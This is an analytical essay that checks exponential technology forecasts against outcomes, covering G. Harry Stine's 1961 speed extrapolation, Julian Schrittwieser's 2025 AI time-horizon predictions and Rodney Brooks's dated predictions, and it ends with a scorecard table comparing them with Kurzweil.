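In 1961 G. Harry Stine, an American rocket engineer and science-fiction writer, complained that other writers were too timid about the future. An excerpt from his article, *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, describes a chart of the highest speeds people had reached. It starts with a walker at 4 miles an hour in 30,000 BC and continues with a horse at 30, a train at 128 in 1905, and an aircraft at twice the speed of sound in 1952. The curve bent upwards even on a logarithmic scale. From it Stine predicted "near-infinite speeds by 1982" for vehicles carrying people, and he worried that this date was too cautious.

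The crew of Apollo 10 reached about 25,000 miles an hour in 1969, and nobody has travelled much faster since.

Stine would have noticed the problem if he had counted doublings. Infinite speed is infinitely many doublings away, so exponential growth never reaches it. Top speeds rose from 500 miles an hour in the late 1930s to 17,500, the speed of an orbiting spacecraft, in 1961, doubling about every four and a half years. At the same pace, people would have been travelling at about 450,000 miles an hour in 1982 and would reach the speed of light around 2029, after another 10 or 11 doublings. This extrapolation is also absurd, but far more modest than Stine's forecast.

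The Australian writer Damien Broderick explains the failure in *STINE* (1997), an e-mail containing a passage from his book *The Spike*. He argues that Stine joined four or five separate histories, each with its own limits, and treated them as one. Joining S-curves can be reasonable, but only if the next vehicle arrives on time, and Stine admitted that he had no idea what it would be. He reasoned that since the curve kept rising, someone must be about to make a great discovery, but the curve would keep rising only if someone did.

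Stine also ignored the speed of light, which physicists had known to be a limit since 1905. Broderick points out that even a 100-ton ship travelling at 99.99% of that speed would carry the energy of well over 100 million megatons of explosive. Stine supported his impossible extrapolation of speed with another impossible one, an energy curve showing that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the whole Sun produces.

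Stine does pass the check on unwelcome results. He extended the population curve just as boldly and concluded that early in the twenty-first century the Earth would not have room for everyone. When Broderick (1996) asked him about the old forecasts, Stine replied that science fiction was still too conservative.

The same kind of chart had produced a correct forecast a few years earlier. According to Stine, officers at the US Air Force's research office drew the speed curve in 1953 and used it to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October of that year. The officers gave no cause for the trend and no limit to it, so their argument failed an important check, but its conclusion was correct almost to the month. They extended the curve by only four years, and governments were already building large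 rockets to carry weapons. Stine told this story afterward, and he didn't say how many other curves the officers had drawn.

Kevin Kelly's blog, The Technium, describes a slide by George Whitesides, then head of the space-tourism company Virgin Galactic. It shows the top speed of human vehicles rising steadily for two centuries and then leveling off. Whitesides noted that people could reach the speed of light by 2060 if the tenfold increases resumed, which Kelly called a "big if".

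### Schrittwieser's forecasts for 2026 and 2027

In September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic who had worked on AlphaGo, published the blog post *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He compared people who thought AI progress was levelling off with those who had dismissed the coronavirus in early 2020. His evidence came from two sets of public results, METR's time horizons and those from GDPval, an OpenAI test in which professionals from 44 occupations compare AI's work with that of human experts without knowing which is which.

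He made three predictions:

| Prediction | Deadline | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI models can work on their own for a full eight-hour day | Mid-2026 | True at 50% success, false at 80% |
| At least one model matches human experts across many industries | End of 2026 | True on GDPval, doubtful in real jobs |
| Models frequently outperform experts on many tasks | End of 2027 | Open, but too vague to fail easily |

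When Schrittwieser wrote, the best model was GPT-5. *tdko's shortform* gives METR's original estimates of its time horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Eight hours was therefore 1.8 doublings away at 50% success and 4.3 at 80%. Schrittwieser didn't say what success rate he had in mind for the eight-hour day. By May 2026 the best model's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, but the best 80% horizon that spring was only 1.5 hours. Few employers would say that a worker who fails half the time can work independently for a day, so the missing success rate is a serious gap in the forecast.

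This case also shows that a sound argument can give the wrong date. A forecaster in September 2025 who started from GPT-5's 50% horizon and used METR's published doubling time of seven months would have predicted a horizon of eight hours in late August 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February, more than six months earlier. Part of the error came from the starting point, because METR later raised its estimate for GPT-5 to 3.6 hours. The rest came from faster growth than assumed. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the doubling time in 2025 at about three and a half months.

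The forecaster could have allowed for this by giving a range. METR's estimates were uncertain by about a factor of two in either direction, which is one doubling, or seven months. A forecast of "between late January 2026 and late March 2027" would have been right.

The same measurements refuted one version of the trend in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. That version grew faster than exponentially and reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of the year. tdko argued in August that GPT-5's 25 minutes was strong evidence against this curve because no model was likely to improve on it eightfold in a few months, and none did.

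Schrittwieser based his second prediction on GDPval. When he wrote, the experts judged the best model's work as good as or better than a human expert's in just under half of the comparisons. In December 2025 OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2, so a model had passed 50% a year ahead of the deadline. But GDPval, like METR's tests, uses well-defined tasks with complete instructions, and the best models still fell short in Hong's tests on real work.

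The post is weakest on what drives the trends and what might stop them. Schrittwieser mostly argued that it would be very surprising if such steady progress suddenly ended. That was enough for a forecast that needed fewer than two more doublings, but it isn't enough for extending the same trend to AGI. Time horizons may also stop being a useful measure over that longer range. Cotra wonders whether the concept breaks down for projects that take several weeks, because several people can share such a project but not a one-hour task.

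Schrittwieser's treatment of GDPval also raises the question of whether he would accept a trend that went against him. The GDPval scores of OpenAI's models seemed to be levelling off. He thought this was mostly because OpenAI had designed GPT-5 for ordinary consumers, and he pointed to a higher score by one of Anthropic's models. Later results proved him right, but readers in September 2025 could not tell whether he had explained the scores correctly or was making an excuse for them.

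### Brooks's dated scepticism

On 1 January 2018, Brooks made predictions about self-driving cars, robots, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that his predictions have held up pretty well, but that he was a little too optimistic overall.

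A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the technology arrives before the stated date. Brooks predicted that electric cars would make up 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5%, so he counts the prediction as correct, though he admits that 2027 was probably "wildly optimistic". Such predictions fairly test his view that enthusiasts expect too much too soon, but not his ability to predict when something will happen.

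In July 2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) graded seven more predictions before their dates had passed, leaving 19 open. Brooks counts six of the seven, all "no earlier than" predictions, as correct. He concedes that the other, that companies would be flying tourists to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, was too optimistic. Early grading is safe for electric cars but riskier for robots that help elderly people out of bed or carry parcels to the door, where he relies on the lack of convincing demonstrations 18 months before the deadline.

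His hardest case is the driverless taxi. In 2018 he predicted that no service would pick up and drop off passengers wherever they liked, even within a limited area, before 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo, Google's driverless taxi company, had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like this, "8 years earlier than I predicted". He doesn't count the prediction as a miss, because Waymo's staff sometimes guide the cars remotely. He puts such cases in a category he calls "hemming and hawing".

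Brooks has a point, since the industry had promised cars that needed no human help. He also warned in his original post that people would claim things had happened when they hadn't. But he added the category only in 2025, and he doesn't apply the strict definition everywhere. For his prediction that 50 large American cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028, he agreed to count services like Waymo's. The looser definition was unlikely to make that prediction fail. Waymo operated in five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. Even if it kept doubling every year, it would have only 20 by the end of 2027 and would not pass 50 until 2029.

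That calculation is exponential, and Brooks is willing to use such reasoning himself. He also admits that he completely missed the exponential growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. It had launched 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later, which he describes as growth of 38% a year.

Brooks is less careful with quantum computers, which could one day break common codes by splitting large numbers into their prime factors. The largest number that such a machine had factored grew from 4 binary digits in 2001 to 35 in late 2024. Each extra digit doubles the size of the number, so Brooks counts 31 doublings in 23 years. He estimates that at this rate it could take another 500 years to reach the 1,024 digits of the smallest codes in use, though his figures give about 730. A forecast like this can depend heavily on which quantity someone chooses to extend. The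 number of digits doubled about every seven years over the same period, and if that continues, the wait is only 36 years. Neither forecast deserves much trust, because engineers improve the machines' size and error rates, and the factoring record reflects that progress only roughly.

Brooks explains in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026) why he expects slow progress. He thinks that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a solid demonstration, that software usually takes another twenty or more to spread, and that a technology needs over fifty years of wide use to reshape the economy. He supports this with well-chosen examples, such as today's neural networks, whose basic unit dates from 1960. But OpenAI reported in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, less than three years after its release. When a reader of the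 post asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that the reader was making the mistake of thinking "this time is different", but he offered no data on whether adoption had sped up.

Very little of this record concerns AGI. One of his predictions was that AI's "next big thing" after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models as fulfilling it, although he did not know in 2018 what the next big thing would be, and these models are themselves a form of deep learning. The predictions that would test his view of machine intelligence are still open. They include an AI with a continuous existence like a mouse's, which he expects no earlier than 2030, and a robot that seems as intelligent as a dog, which he expects no earlier than 2048.

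Brooks's newer forecasts will be harder to grade. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, he says that robots' dexterity will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, and that language models able to explain which data led to their answers will be "key" to sensible uses. Graders could disagree about what counts as "pathetic" or "key".

### Results

The table summarises the four cases. Adding up the passes would be misleading, because Stine has more than Schrittwieser even though known physics ruled out Stine's conclusion. Schrittwieser's failure to name a cause did little harm over two doublings, but the same failure ruined a forecast that needed infinitely many.

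| Check | Kurzweil | Stine | Schrittwieser | Brooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity named and measured | Partly: "calculations" undefined | Pass | Pass | Partly: clear for car sales, disputed for driverless taxis |
| Whole series shown, misses included | Fail: counts many misses as hits | Partly: long series, but cites only a forecast that succeeded | Pass | Pass: reviews every prediction yearly |
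| Link to the problem argued | Partly: admits that hardware is not enough | Pass: speed is the goal itself | Partly: adds a test covering 44 occupations | Partly: few predictions bear on AGI |
| Cause and nearest limit stated | Partly: gives a cause, misses a nearby limit | Fail | Fail | Partly: explains slow adoption, not why it can't speed up |
| Distance in doublings, as a range | Partly: sets a target level, underestimates the error | Fail: infinitely many | Partly: clear target, no range | Partly: a few time windows, mostly single years |
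| Dated and able to fail | Pass | Pass | Partly: one clear forecast, two vague ones | Pass for 2018, partly for the newer ones |
| Same method where unwelcome | Fail: no chart of life expectancy | Pass: extends population too | Partly: explains away an apparent slowdown | Partly: admits missing Falcon 9, dismisses faster adoption |
| Outcome by December 2026 | Computing forecast missed by years; human-level AI open until 2029 | Wrong | First forecast right at 50% success, second right on one test, third open | Mostly right about delays; driverless taxis arguably eight years early |
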